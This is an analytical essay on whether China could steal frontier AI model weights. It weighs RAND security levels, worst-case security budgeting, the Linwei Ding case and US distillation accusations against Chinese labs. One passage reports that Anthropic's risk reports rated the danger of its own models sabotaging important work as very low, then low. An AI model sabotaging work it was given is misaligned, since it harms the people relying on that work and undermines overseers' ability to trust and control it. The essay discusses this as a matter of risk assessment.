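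A thief would need to operate at scale to gain an economic advantage from a stolen model. Taking business from American AI companies would require serving millions of people on chips that China has in limited supply. The thief would also struggle to sell the model abroad, because the original developer could recognize the weights if it obtained them, and foreign customers would risk lawsuits and sanctions. Using the model only within China would avoid some of these problems, but there it would compete with legal Chinese models that are a few months behind.

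Military uses fall between these extremes. A team of hackers or intelligence analysts might need only a few copies, while an army that wanted AI agents in every headquarters would need a large share of the country's chips and years of training and testing. Jamestown Foundation research cited by Just Security found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The Chinese military is therefore already learning to use language models, which would help it use a stolen one. But the stolen model would replace a fairly good one, so the military would gain less than if it had none.

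## Worst-case assumptions in security design and in public claims

Engineers guarding an AI model usually pick the strongest attacker they could plausibly face, assume it will try to steal the model, and build defenses to match. They rarely consider that an army with a good model of its own gains less from stealing a better one. In Singer's formula, threat = capability × intent, they deliberately set intent to 1. This worst-case assumption is a design choice, but readers can mistake the assumption for a finding about a real adversary when the news reports a company's security rating.

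### Why engineers assume a strong, willing attacker

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to use only ciphers that would stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about them except the key. Cryptographers still follow this advice. They can assume that an enemy will learn how a cipher works without predicting that it will happen, because the assumption has few drawbacks and wrongly assuming the opposite could expose every message.

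Protecting an AI model costs much more, but there are good reasons to make the same assumption. Strong defenses can take years to build, and a company may not get proof that a state wants its model until after the model has been stolen. RAND (2024) argued that if models became much more capable within a few years, protecting them would take far more investment than companies were on course to make, and that the investment had to start immediately.

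A developer can't get a copied file back. RAND counted one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Neither leak required a break-in. The first was Meta's LLaMA, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral, which an employee of one of Mistral's customers put online in January 2024.

In December 2026 large technology companies urged organizations to switch to new encryption standards sooner, although American officials saw no immediate or widespread threat. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains that spies can store encrypted data now and decrypt it when they have the means. Switching after the old methods fail wouldn't protect data that spies have already copied.

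Attackers also choose where to attack. Past hail helps engineers estimate next year's hail because hail doesn't respond to stronger roofs, but a thief who finds one route closed looks for another, so past break-ins are a poor guide to the next one. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its data had used a flaw in a data collection platform to reach Claude Mythos Preview. They didn't get the model's weights, but Anthropic's risk assessment two months earlier "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

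RAND accepted fairly weak evidence when it listed its 38 ways to steal model weights. An attack qualified if someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts testified that it had happened but the evidence was secret. Testimony based on secret evidence can be a good enough reason to defend against an attack, but it is a poor basis for accusing a country of theft.

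### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted hacking operations into five classes by skill and resources. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop most operations in the matching class.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Most that such an operation might use |
|---|---|---|
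| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

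The classes are thresholds on a continuum, so having $2 million doesn't make an attacker equivalent to a state. They also describe operations rather than countries. China could run a standard operation against one company and a top-priority operation against another, depending on how much it wanted what each company had. A company at SL4 should usually stop a standard operation but probably not a top-priority one. Saying only that a company is "vulnerable to China" therefore leaves out how much effort China would need to make.

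A security level describes the attacks a system should withstand without predicting them, much as a building code can require a tower to survive a magnitude 7 earthquake without forecasting one. RAND asked its experts how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. The scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Even if accurate, the scores concern the second step of the four-step chain, whether an attempt would succeed, and give no probability for the first, that someone will try.

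The RAND report also does not recommend SL5 for every model. RAND left out models whose weights are not critical to secure, and pointed out that guarding a copy of a model anyone can download has no value.

### The worst outcome and the average outcome

A company that wants to limit its worst outcome can use the minimax rule, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. To minimize expected loss, it would instead weigh each result by its probability. In this invented example, each amount includes the cost of security and the average damage from theft.

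| Design | No serious attempt | Serious attempt | Average if the chance of an attempt is 2% | Average if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security | $1 billion | $41 billion | $1.8 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Strong security | $5 billion | $9 billion | $5.1 billion | $5.8 billion |

A company using minimax would choose strong security, because its worst-case loss is $9 billion, compared with $41 billion for ordinary security. It would make the same choice even if the chance of an attempt were one in a million. A company minimizing expected loss would choose ordinary security if the chance were 2 percent and strong security if it were 20 percent, with the break-even point at about 11 percent. It can therefore choose without a precise forecast, as long as it can judge whether the chance is above or below about 11 percent.

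The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to minimax reasoning in a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking*. He called it "only half of the cost-benefit equation", since it treats an improbable disaster as certain and neglects the costs of precautions. He also complained that it unfairly requires people to prove that a disaster is impossible, and that it can support either side of an argument. For example, it could justify invading Iraq because Saddam Hussein might otherwise use nuclear weapons, or not invading because the whole Middle East might descend into violence.

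Stronger security has drawbacks for AI companies. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council, says it would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that such measures could slow model development. RAND also noted that companies can't simply disconnect their models, because customers expect to use them online at any hour.

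Minimax can also justify more drastic measures than its users intend. If abandoning the model in the table would cost $8 billion in lost profit, a company using minimax would abandon it, because a thief would then have nothing to steal and $8 billion is less than $9 billion. Harjas (2026) comes close to accepting this in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, arguing that American companies should not push AI forward until they can keep state hackers out. Someone else could imagine a disaster in which the Americans pause and China overtakes them without stealing anything. Choosing whether to pause therefore requires some estimate of how likely each disaster is.

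### When a loss cannot be undone

The best reply to Schneier is that some mistakes are permanent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who is unsure what a wild valley will be worth can wait and build on it later, but can't restore it after building. If the developer expects to learn more about the valley's value, leaving it alone is worth more than comparing average payoffs suggests, because it keeps both choices open.

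Model weights are similar, because a company can relax its security next year but can't recall a stolen copy. This justifies more caution than the 11 percent break-even point implies, if the company expects to learn something useful by waiting, such as how dangerous the model is.

The irreversibility of theft doesn't justify ignoring its probability. Money spent on a sealed data center is also hard to recover, so irreversibility favors cheap precautions, such as limiting who can copy the weights, more clearly than expensive ones. A stolen model also loses much of its value as competitors catch up, so the thief's advantage may last only months, even if the theft is permanent. The case for worst-case design is much stronger if someone could use the model to help build a biological weapon, because the deaths would be permanent.

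### How a loss estimate becomes a budget

Companies have to turn these arguments into an amount of money. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland asked how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. Their model starts with the expected loss if the company spends nothing extra. Spending reduces the probability, but each dollar does less than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss:

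total cost = spending + (remaining probability of a breach × damage)

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves linking security spending to risk, the budget with the lowest total cost is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss before that spending. The best budget is often far lower.

An inflated loss estimate raises the ceiling by the same factor. The table applies the rule to the three analysts from the earlier four-step chain example. In the last column, spending $1 billion is assumed to cut the expected loss to a half, $2 billion to a third, $3 billion to a quarter, and so on.

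| Analyst | Expected loss | Ceiling on spending | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understated | $1.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Careful | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Overstated | $32.8 billion | $12.1 billion | $4.7 billion |

The overstated estimate is five times the careful one, but it justifies a budget only about three times as large, because security spending has diminishing returns. If the careful estimate is right, a company with the best budget has a total cost of $4.1 billion. A company that believed the high estimate would have a total cost of $5.9 billion, mostly for security it didn't need. One that believed the low estimate would also have a total cost of $5.9 billion, mostly in expected losses from theft. In this example, overstating the threat costs as much as understating it by the same factor.

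The 37 percent rule depends on how risk falls as spending rises. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the best budget can reach 50 percent of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own general conditions, and almost 100 percent under slightly looser ones. If every dollar removed the same amount of risk until none was left, a company could sensibly spend almost as much as it expected to lose. This may matter for AI companies, because isolating half of a network might achieve little until the rest is isolated too.

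Gordon and Loeb also didn't intend their model to cover catastrophic losses or the loss of national assets, which people fear most from the theft of a frontier AI model. Their model also counts only the company's own losses. Suppose the company would bear only $20 billion of the $60 billion in harm in the careful estimate, and the public would bear the rest. The company's best budget would then be about $0.5 billion, less than a third of what would be best for everyone. This gap is an argument for regulation even under the careful estimate.

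### The Financial Times report of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing security reviews, that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

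The rating is similar to the earlier one in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, but it is not entirely clear who made it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND with writing the standards used in the assessment. Anthropic, in its objection, said RAND had conducted the assessments themselves, without access to the company's internal systems. Without that access, an assessor could miss secret defenses or secret flaws, so the rating could be too low or too high. Anthropic's objection is therefore a reason to trust the rating less, but not to think the company's security is better than reported.

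Anthropic had also conceded, in its risk report of August 14, 2026, that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, describes an appendix on protecting weights. The company designed its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, and put those insiders and states out of scope. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals, so the exclusion of sophisticated insiders might be why someone would put Anthropic just below that level.

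Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it rents computing power from more and more providers, some with weaker security than others, and because it thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenses are maturing. As Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, attackers may also become more likely to try stealing the weights, because other ways of getting an unrestricted model will be more difficult.

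The appendix lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. Keeping weak points secret is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work. An independent reviewer could have seen more, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the document.

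Break-ins are better evidence than a security rating in one respect, because they show what somebody managed to do. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI. Harjas, who dates the break-in to July, reports that the firm took control of two employee accounts, and concludes that a state's hackers could "easily" steal the leading companies' secrets. That worry is fair for secrets that ordinary employees can see, but the argument is weaker for model weights, which a company can keep behind further barriers that Hacktron may never have reached. Like the security rating, the break-in also doesn't show whether a state has tried.

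### From a rating to a headline

Within two days of the Financial Times report, other outlets and writers had retold it in stronger terms. Hindustan Times ran the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), and ynet's headline mentioned a possible theft. Harjas's essay, published on December 6, makes a broader argument in the same debate.

| Wording | Where it appeared | What it claims |
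|---|---|---|
| "At or just below" level 3 | Faisal | How good the defenses are |
| "Below the required" level 3 standard | Summary of Mehta's article | A lower rating, now also called a requirement |
| Systems "vulnerable" to government hackers | Headline in Hindustan Times | What could happen if a state tried |
| A fear that Chinese hackers could steal the technology | Headline in ynet | A possible theft by a particular country |
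| Companies "about to hand superintelligence to China" | Title of Harjas's essay | A forecast |

Most of these writers qualified their claims further down. Mehta's own article has "at or below" level 3, and ynet's headline keeps the word "could". But many people read only headlines, and anyone who read only the last row would think a theft was imminent, even though the evidence had not changed since the first row.

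Each kind of claim needs different evidence. An engineer designing against a top-priority Chinese operation has to show only that such an operation is plausible and that the defenses are worth their cost. The claim that China could steal the weights if it tried needs evidence about the defenses, which the ratings and Anthropic's admission provide. The claim that China is stealing the weights needs evidence of a theft, such as traces in a company's logs or a copy of the model on a Chinese server. None of the people quoted about the Financial Times report offered evidence of a theft or claimed that one had happened.

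A company makes the reverse mistake if it refuses to prepare for state hackers because nobody has proved a theft, since a precaution requires less evidence than an accusation. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, says AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She can support that without proving that China has stolen anything, as long as she shows that the extra security would be worth its cost.

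Official language can also blur caution and evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* kept them separate when it discussed the danger that the company's models might sabotage important work. The company prioritized this danger because the harm could be enormous and was "at least plausible", but it judged the current risk to be "very low but not negligible". In August it raised the rating to "low" as a precaution, while acknowledging that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Someone who saw only the new label could not tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from caution. A company could avoid this by publishing its best estimate and its safety margin separately, as an engineer might list both the 20 tons a bridge is expected to carry and the 60 tons it is built to hold.

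Better information would also reduce the need for worst-case assumptions. Rosen wants the US government to share its classified threat assessments with AI companies. If the assessments show which models a state's hackers have looked for and how much effort they have made, engineers could decide which models need SL5.

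## Warnings since 2023 that China will steal frontier AI

American officials have kept secret most of what they know about Chinese interest in AI companies, but they and others have warned about it publicly since early 2023. The early warnings were about hackers, spies and disloyal employees. Most warnings in 2026 have been about distillation, which a Chinese company can do with only a model's answers. Enough time has passed to check several of the warnings.

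### The FBI and its allies in 2023

Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told the World Economic Forum in January 2023 that China had built its AI ambitions on "massive troves of intellectual property and sensitive data" stolen over the years, according to The New York Sun's *FBI Chief Sounds Alarm on Communist China's Artificial Intelligence Drive* (2023). That October, Wray appeared at Stanford with the heads of the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security services, the first time all five had spoken together in public. He described the Chinese as "keenly interested in stealing our AI" and said China's hacking program was bigger than those of all other major nations combined, according to a Hoover Institution transcript (2023).

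Wray's stated reason was that America leads the world in AI. That is a good argument from motive, given China's record in other industries, but it isn't a report of an attempt. He also gave no figures for his comparison of hacking programs, and others have since repeated it as evidence.

Read narrowly, Wray's warning at Stanford was already correct when he gave it. Six months earlier, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, had finished copying thousands of pages about the company's AI systems, though prosecutors revealed this only in March 2024. But Ding was starting a business, so the case is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wanted. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

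### Predictions from 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded an AI investment firm, made the boldest prediction with a deadline. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he wrote that American companies would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The 24 months ended in June 2026.

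Aschenbrenner had three kinds of evidence: a long list of what state hackers had done elsewhere, the arrest of Ding, and signs of weak security at AI companies, including Google DeepMind's admission that it was at the lowest level of its own security scale. The list and the weak security show that state hackers had the capability and opportunity to steal AI technology, but only the Ding case involved an actual theft. Aschenbrenner called that case "probably just the tip of the iceberg".

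No leak of a key breakthrough to the Chinese government has become public. That counts only slightly against the prediction, since a method can leak in a conversation. Aschenbrenner also didn't define "key breakthrough", so people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether he was right.

Some of his other expectations are easier to check. He thought American companies would be years ahead by default, and that China's likeliest way to stay competitive was through their failure to protect their secrets. China has stayed competitive, about seven months behind on average, so on his theory something important probably leaked. But Chinese researchers seem to have reached one of the breakthroughs he had in mind without espionage. He expected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to help AI improve beyond the limits of training on internet text. OpenAI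 demonstrated this in September 2024 with a model called o1 and kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, said the paper showed that DeepSeek had found some of the core ideas independently. Knowing that an approach works helps competitors a lot, and no security measure can hide that it works once the product is on sale.

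Aschenbrenner also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said his "own assumption" was that China had fully penetrated every American AI lab and was downloading all their research and code each night. If that were true and Chinese AI companies were getting the material, they should not be months behind American ones. A Chinese ministry could be withholding it from them, but it is hard to see why it would do so for years.

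Gladstone AI, a small firm that advises federal agencies, made a similar claim that month. Edouard Harris, one of its founders, told The Washington Times (2024) that what Americans develop is "being stolen on a routine basis". Gladstone's evidence came from unnamed employees of AI companies, who described habits such as working on laptops at Starbucks. Those habits make theft easier but don't show that any has happened. The State Department, which had worked with Gladstone on the investigation, said the findings did not explicitly represent the government's views.

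Harris also passed on a story about a security official at one AI company who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had yet matched the company's own. Gladstone found this absurd, since a careful thief would hide what it had stolen. Gladstone was right that the official was far too confident. But the official's observation still had some value, because stolen methods should eventually improve Chinese models, and a long period without such improvement would be evidence that nobody was using them.

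Gladstone's next report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), covered sabotage as well as theft. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one attack that might cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The public version of the report leaves out the details, so outsiders can't judge whether the attack would work. Harris and Harris also predicted that deliveries of Chinese-made transformers and generators would slow "mysteriously", and that this would be a sign that China was diverting them to its own data centers. But a worldwide rush to build data centers would also lengthen the wait for this equipment, even if China diverted none of it. A better test would be to compare delays for American and European buyers ordering from the same factories.

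At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and amounted to a few lines of code. He said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. He cited no specific case, but he was more careful than most of the other speakers, who did not distinguish attempted theft from successful theft.

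### What the Linwei Ding case proved

The case against Ding is the only one of these claims that has been argued before a jury. Google hired him in 2019. From the spring of 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the prosecutors' total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages over a year. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the figure as more than 2,000 pages, probably because it counts only those that contained trade secrets.

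The files described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They contained no model weights. They would help someone build the machines used to train models, provided that person could also get the chips made. Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but no public evidence shows that he or anyone else built one.

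In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official said that he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". A policy brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cited the conviction as an example of China's efforts to use espionage to get around American export controls. However, according to a defense motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the jury found that prosecutors had failed to prove 97 of the 112 trade secrets they alleged.

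On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but the evidence of that intent came from the autumn of 2023, about five months after the copying had ended. That autumn Ding applied to a government talent-recruitment program in Shanghai and hoped to work with two state-controlled organizations. Prosecutors argued that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer that December as part of the same scheme, but Chhabria thought the crime was complete in April.

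Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial had tied the people Ding worked with in China to the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his conclusion that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

The case proved theft, but not that the Chinese government directed it. Even the original verdict would not have proved that, because Chhabria had ruled earlier, as Courthouse News reported, that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The jury therefore never had to decide whether Beijing was behind it.

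An acquittal doesn't prove innocence, and prosecutors sometimes keep secret evidence out of court. FDD noted before the ruling that such cases often fail because intent to benefit Beijing is hard to prove. But this one looks much more like a man starting a company than an intelligence operation. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and Ding had to apply to a startup incubator for seed money.

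The case is better evidence about the second step of the four-step chain. An ordinary engineer at Google, one of the companies best equipped to notice, copied confidential files for a year using nothing more advanced than a notes application. Google's logs didn't stop him, though investigators later used them to reconstruct what he had done.

Ding was sentenced to a year in prison minus one day and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, the incubator and three related investment entities. It described the theft as benefiting Ding and Chinese technology companies, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). This claim is weaker than the FBI's in January, and it fits the evidence.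 Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### Anthropic's evidence of distillation

Accusations of distillation are separate from these warnings. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

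| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | The same kind of data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request data and servers, with timing that fit its published product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers.

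The MiniMax evidence is the strongest. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also describes tens of thousands of near-identical prompts, all aimed at a few skills. These are harder to explain as ordinary use than the quick switch, since an ordinary customer might also try a new model on its first day.

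The case against DeepSeek rests on far fewer requests, 150,000. A company could make that many by testing Claude six times on 50 benchmarks of 500 questions each, and AI companies test their rivals' models all the time. But testing would not explain all the prompts Anthropic describes. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a model but not for benchmarking one. Others had Claude grade answers, apparently so that DeepSeek could use the grades in reinforcement learning.

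Anthropic published no account records or samples of real traffic, only one prompt that approximates those it saw. Outsiders therefore have to trust its "high confidence", as they did with its 2025 espionage report. But Anthropic does see the requests directly. OpenAI and Google said that month that they had also been victims, according to Lawfare, though the attack Google described involved only 100,000 queries.

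Anthropic also used the accusation to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It argued that fast Chinese progress doesn't show the controls are failing, because the progress depends in significant part on copying, and copying on this scale requires advanced chips. It concluded that the controls are more necessary than ever. That may be right, but slow Chinese progress would presumably also have counted as a success for the controls, and Anthropic did not say what rate of progress would be evidence against them.

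Anthropic accused the three companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation that they had "violated corporate law". A breach of contract can lead to a lawsuit, but it isn't theft of the kind Ding committed.

### The White House memo and the charge against Moonshot

In an April 23 memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. With that phrase, he stated where the entities were but not whom they worked for. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* described the accused as "China-backed actors" in its first sentence and as "China" in its headline.

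Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them build defenses. He also argued that models built on distillation have "fragile foundations", and that their makers should trust them less as detection improves. This argument fits poorly with the warning that distillation threatens America's lead, but it implies a testable prediction. If Chinese models depend on copying, they should fall further behind once American companies learn to stop it.

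Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models on some tests. On July 22 Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, and called it stealing. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist". Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several AI researchers replied that the officials had given no justification and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright point is a fair objection to the word "heist", but it doesn't bear on whether Moonshot trained on Fable 5's answers.

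Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, argued that the timing ruled this out. Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, he wrote, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

The first date is wrong. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9, withdrew it three days later when the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and restored it on July 1. Moonshot could therefore have begun collecting the model's answers 36 days before K3's launch. Xian was nearly right about how long the model was on sale, which was only about 17 of those days.

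Seventeen days might be plenty of time to collect the answers and train on them. Late in R1's training, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. A network of 20,000 accounts could collect that many in three days if each account sent 14 questions a day. Moonshot could then have trained a mostly finished model on the answers, which takes far less time than training one from the beginning.

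The dates rule out the strongest version of the charge, that most of what K3 can do came from Fable 5, because Moonshot must have done most of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters before Fable 5 existed. Moonshot may still have used Fable 5 to improve K3 at the end. It may also have copied earlier Claude models, which Xian's argument doesn't address.

### Checking the September advisory

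The American government made its fullest accusation on September 8, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" over "millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. They describe how the companies bought access and which skills the companies wanted, and they name dozens of American models. The agencies give almost no figures for any single company and do not explain how they know which answers were used to train which Chinese model.

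Readers can at least check the model names against release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which it built on V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. It later released new versions of both, which could explain some of the mismatch.

| American model on the list | Released | Earliest DeepSeek version it could have helped train |
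|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, May 28, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | R1 update, with six days to spare |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, with about two weeks to spare |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

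Later versions can therefore explain every model in the table, as long as "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, but they don't explain the dates. Grok 4 fits a loose reading of "mid-2025", but nobody could have copied Sonnet 4.5 before the end of September. The last four models also came out too late for any version of R1. Most likely, either the copying continued through 2025 and the agencies gave the wrong end date, or the agencies merged several campaigns into one list.

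The agencies made other mistakes. They name a "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never sold, and presumably meant GPT-4.1 nano. The list for Moonshot has both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one model. The agencies describe the targets as restricted and proprietary, but the same list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away under a license that lets anyone use them.

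These errors suggest that nobody checked the lists closely, though they don't show that the copying didn't happen. Readers can't check the parts that rest on secret evidence.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out "the true cost" of the copied data. The figure does understate what V3 cost to develop, but DeepSeek said when it published the figure that earlier research and experiments were excluded. Adding the price of the copied answers would hardly change the total. If the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted averaged 2,000 tokens each, a number assumed here for illustration, they would come to 300 million tokens and cost $4,500 at $15 per million, the list price of Claude Sonnet's output. Even 10 billion tokens would cost only $150,000. The agencies may have been thinking of what American companies spent on building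 the models that gave the answers. That sum is much larger, and it gives those companies good reason to be angry, but it was not one of DeepSeek's costs.

The agencies' only claim about the Chinese government's role is that it "likely" knew about the campaigns, and they don't explain why they think so. Knowing about the campaigns wouldn't show that the government was involved, since officials could have read Anthropic's accusation in February. CyberScoop nevertheless summarized the advisory as describing a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", which would mean that the government, rather than the companies, planned the campaigns.

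### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese AI

The agencies' most important claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the companies gain from distillation, and the agencies have not published a better measure.

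A company like DeepSeek trains a model on trillions of tokens, from which the model picks up general knowledge. The model learns to reason step by step or use tools from a much smaller set of examples near the end of training. A few million copied answers could supply all the examples for that stage several times over, so it is unfair to the agencies to judge the copied answers by their small share of the total tokens.

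In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reports training the base version of V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. The finished R1, which also learned from examples, scored about 80 percent. Most of the gain therefore came without copying anyone's reasoning at that stage, although V3's earlier training data included a great deal of internet text, some of it generated by ChatGPT.

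In the other experiment, DeepSeek trained a much smaller model in two ways. The model scored 47 percent on the same competition after reinforcement learning and about 73 percent after imitating R1's answers. So distillation works very well when the teacher is far ahead of the student. Chinese companies' largest models are much closer to their American teachers. Training the same large model with and without the copied answers would settle the matter, but nobody has published that experiment.

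Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a repeated cycle of copying and release explains such a steady lag better than independent innovation does. Mahmood (2026), who helped write that report, cited Epoch AI's average lag of seven months in testimony to Congress.

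Epoch AI measured the lag but not its cause. Its average goes back to 2023, before the earliest campaign the agencies allege, and the gap has varied between 4 and 14 months. A steady lag would also appear if Chinese researchers read American papers, tried American products and took a few months to work out how to match them. The institute could test its explanation against this one by looking at a Chinese company that lost access to American models. If distillation is the core, that company's next model should be clearly worse than its rivals'.

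The evidence readily supports the narrower claim that distillation probably saved several Chinese companies time and money, especially in coding and tool use, which is what they asked Claude about. How much it saved is unknown, and the US government may act before finding out. An analyst quoted by ASIS International said that beliefs linking China's AI progress to security concerns are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

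### How the claims stand in December 2026

In this table, "unsupported" means that no public evidence backs the claim, which may still be true.

| Claim | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer stole Google's AI secrets to build a company in China | Confirmed, pending appeal | The judge upheld the theft convictions |
| China is keenly interested in stealing American AI (Wray) | Partly supported | Individuals and companies have tried to get it, but no state attempt on a model is public |
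| Chinese companies trained on the answers of Claude and other American models | Partly supported | Several companies and agencies report it, from data they have not released |
| Moonshot used Fable 5's answers for Kimi K3 | Partly supported | The agencies assert it and the dates allow it |
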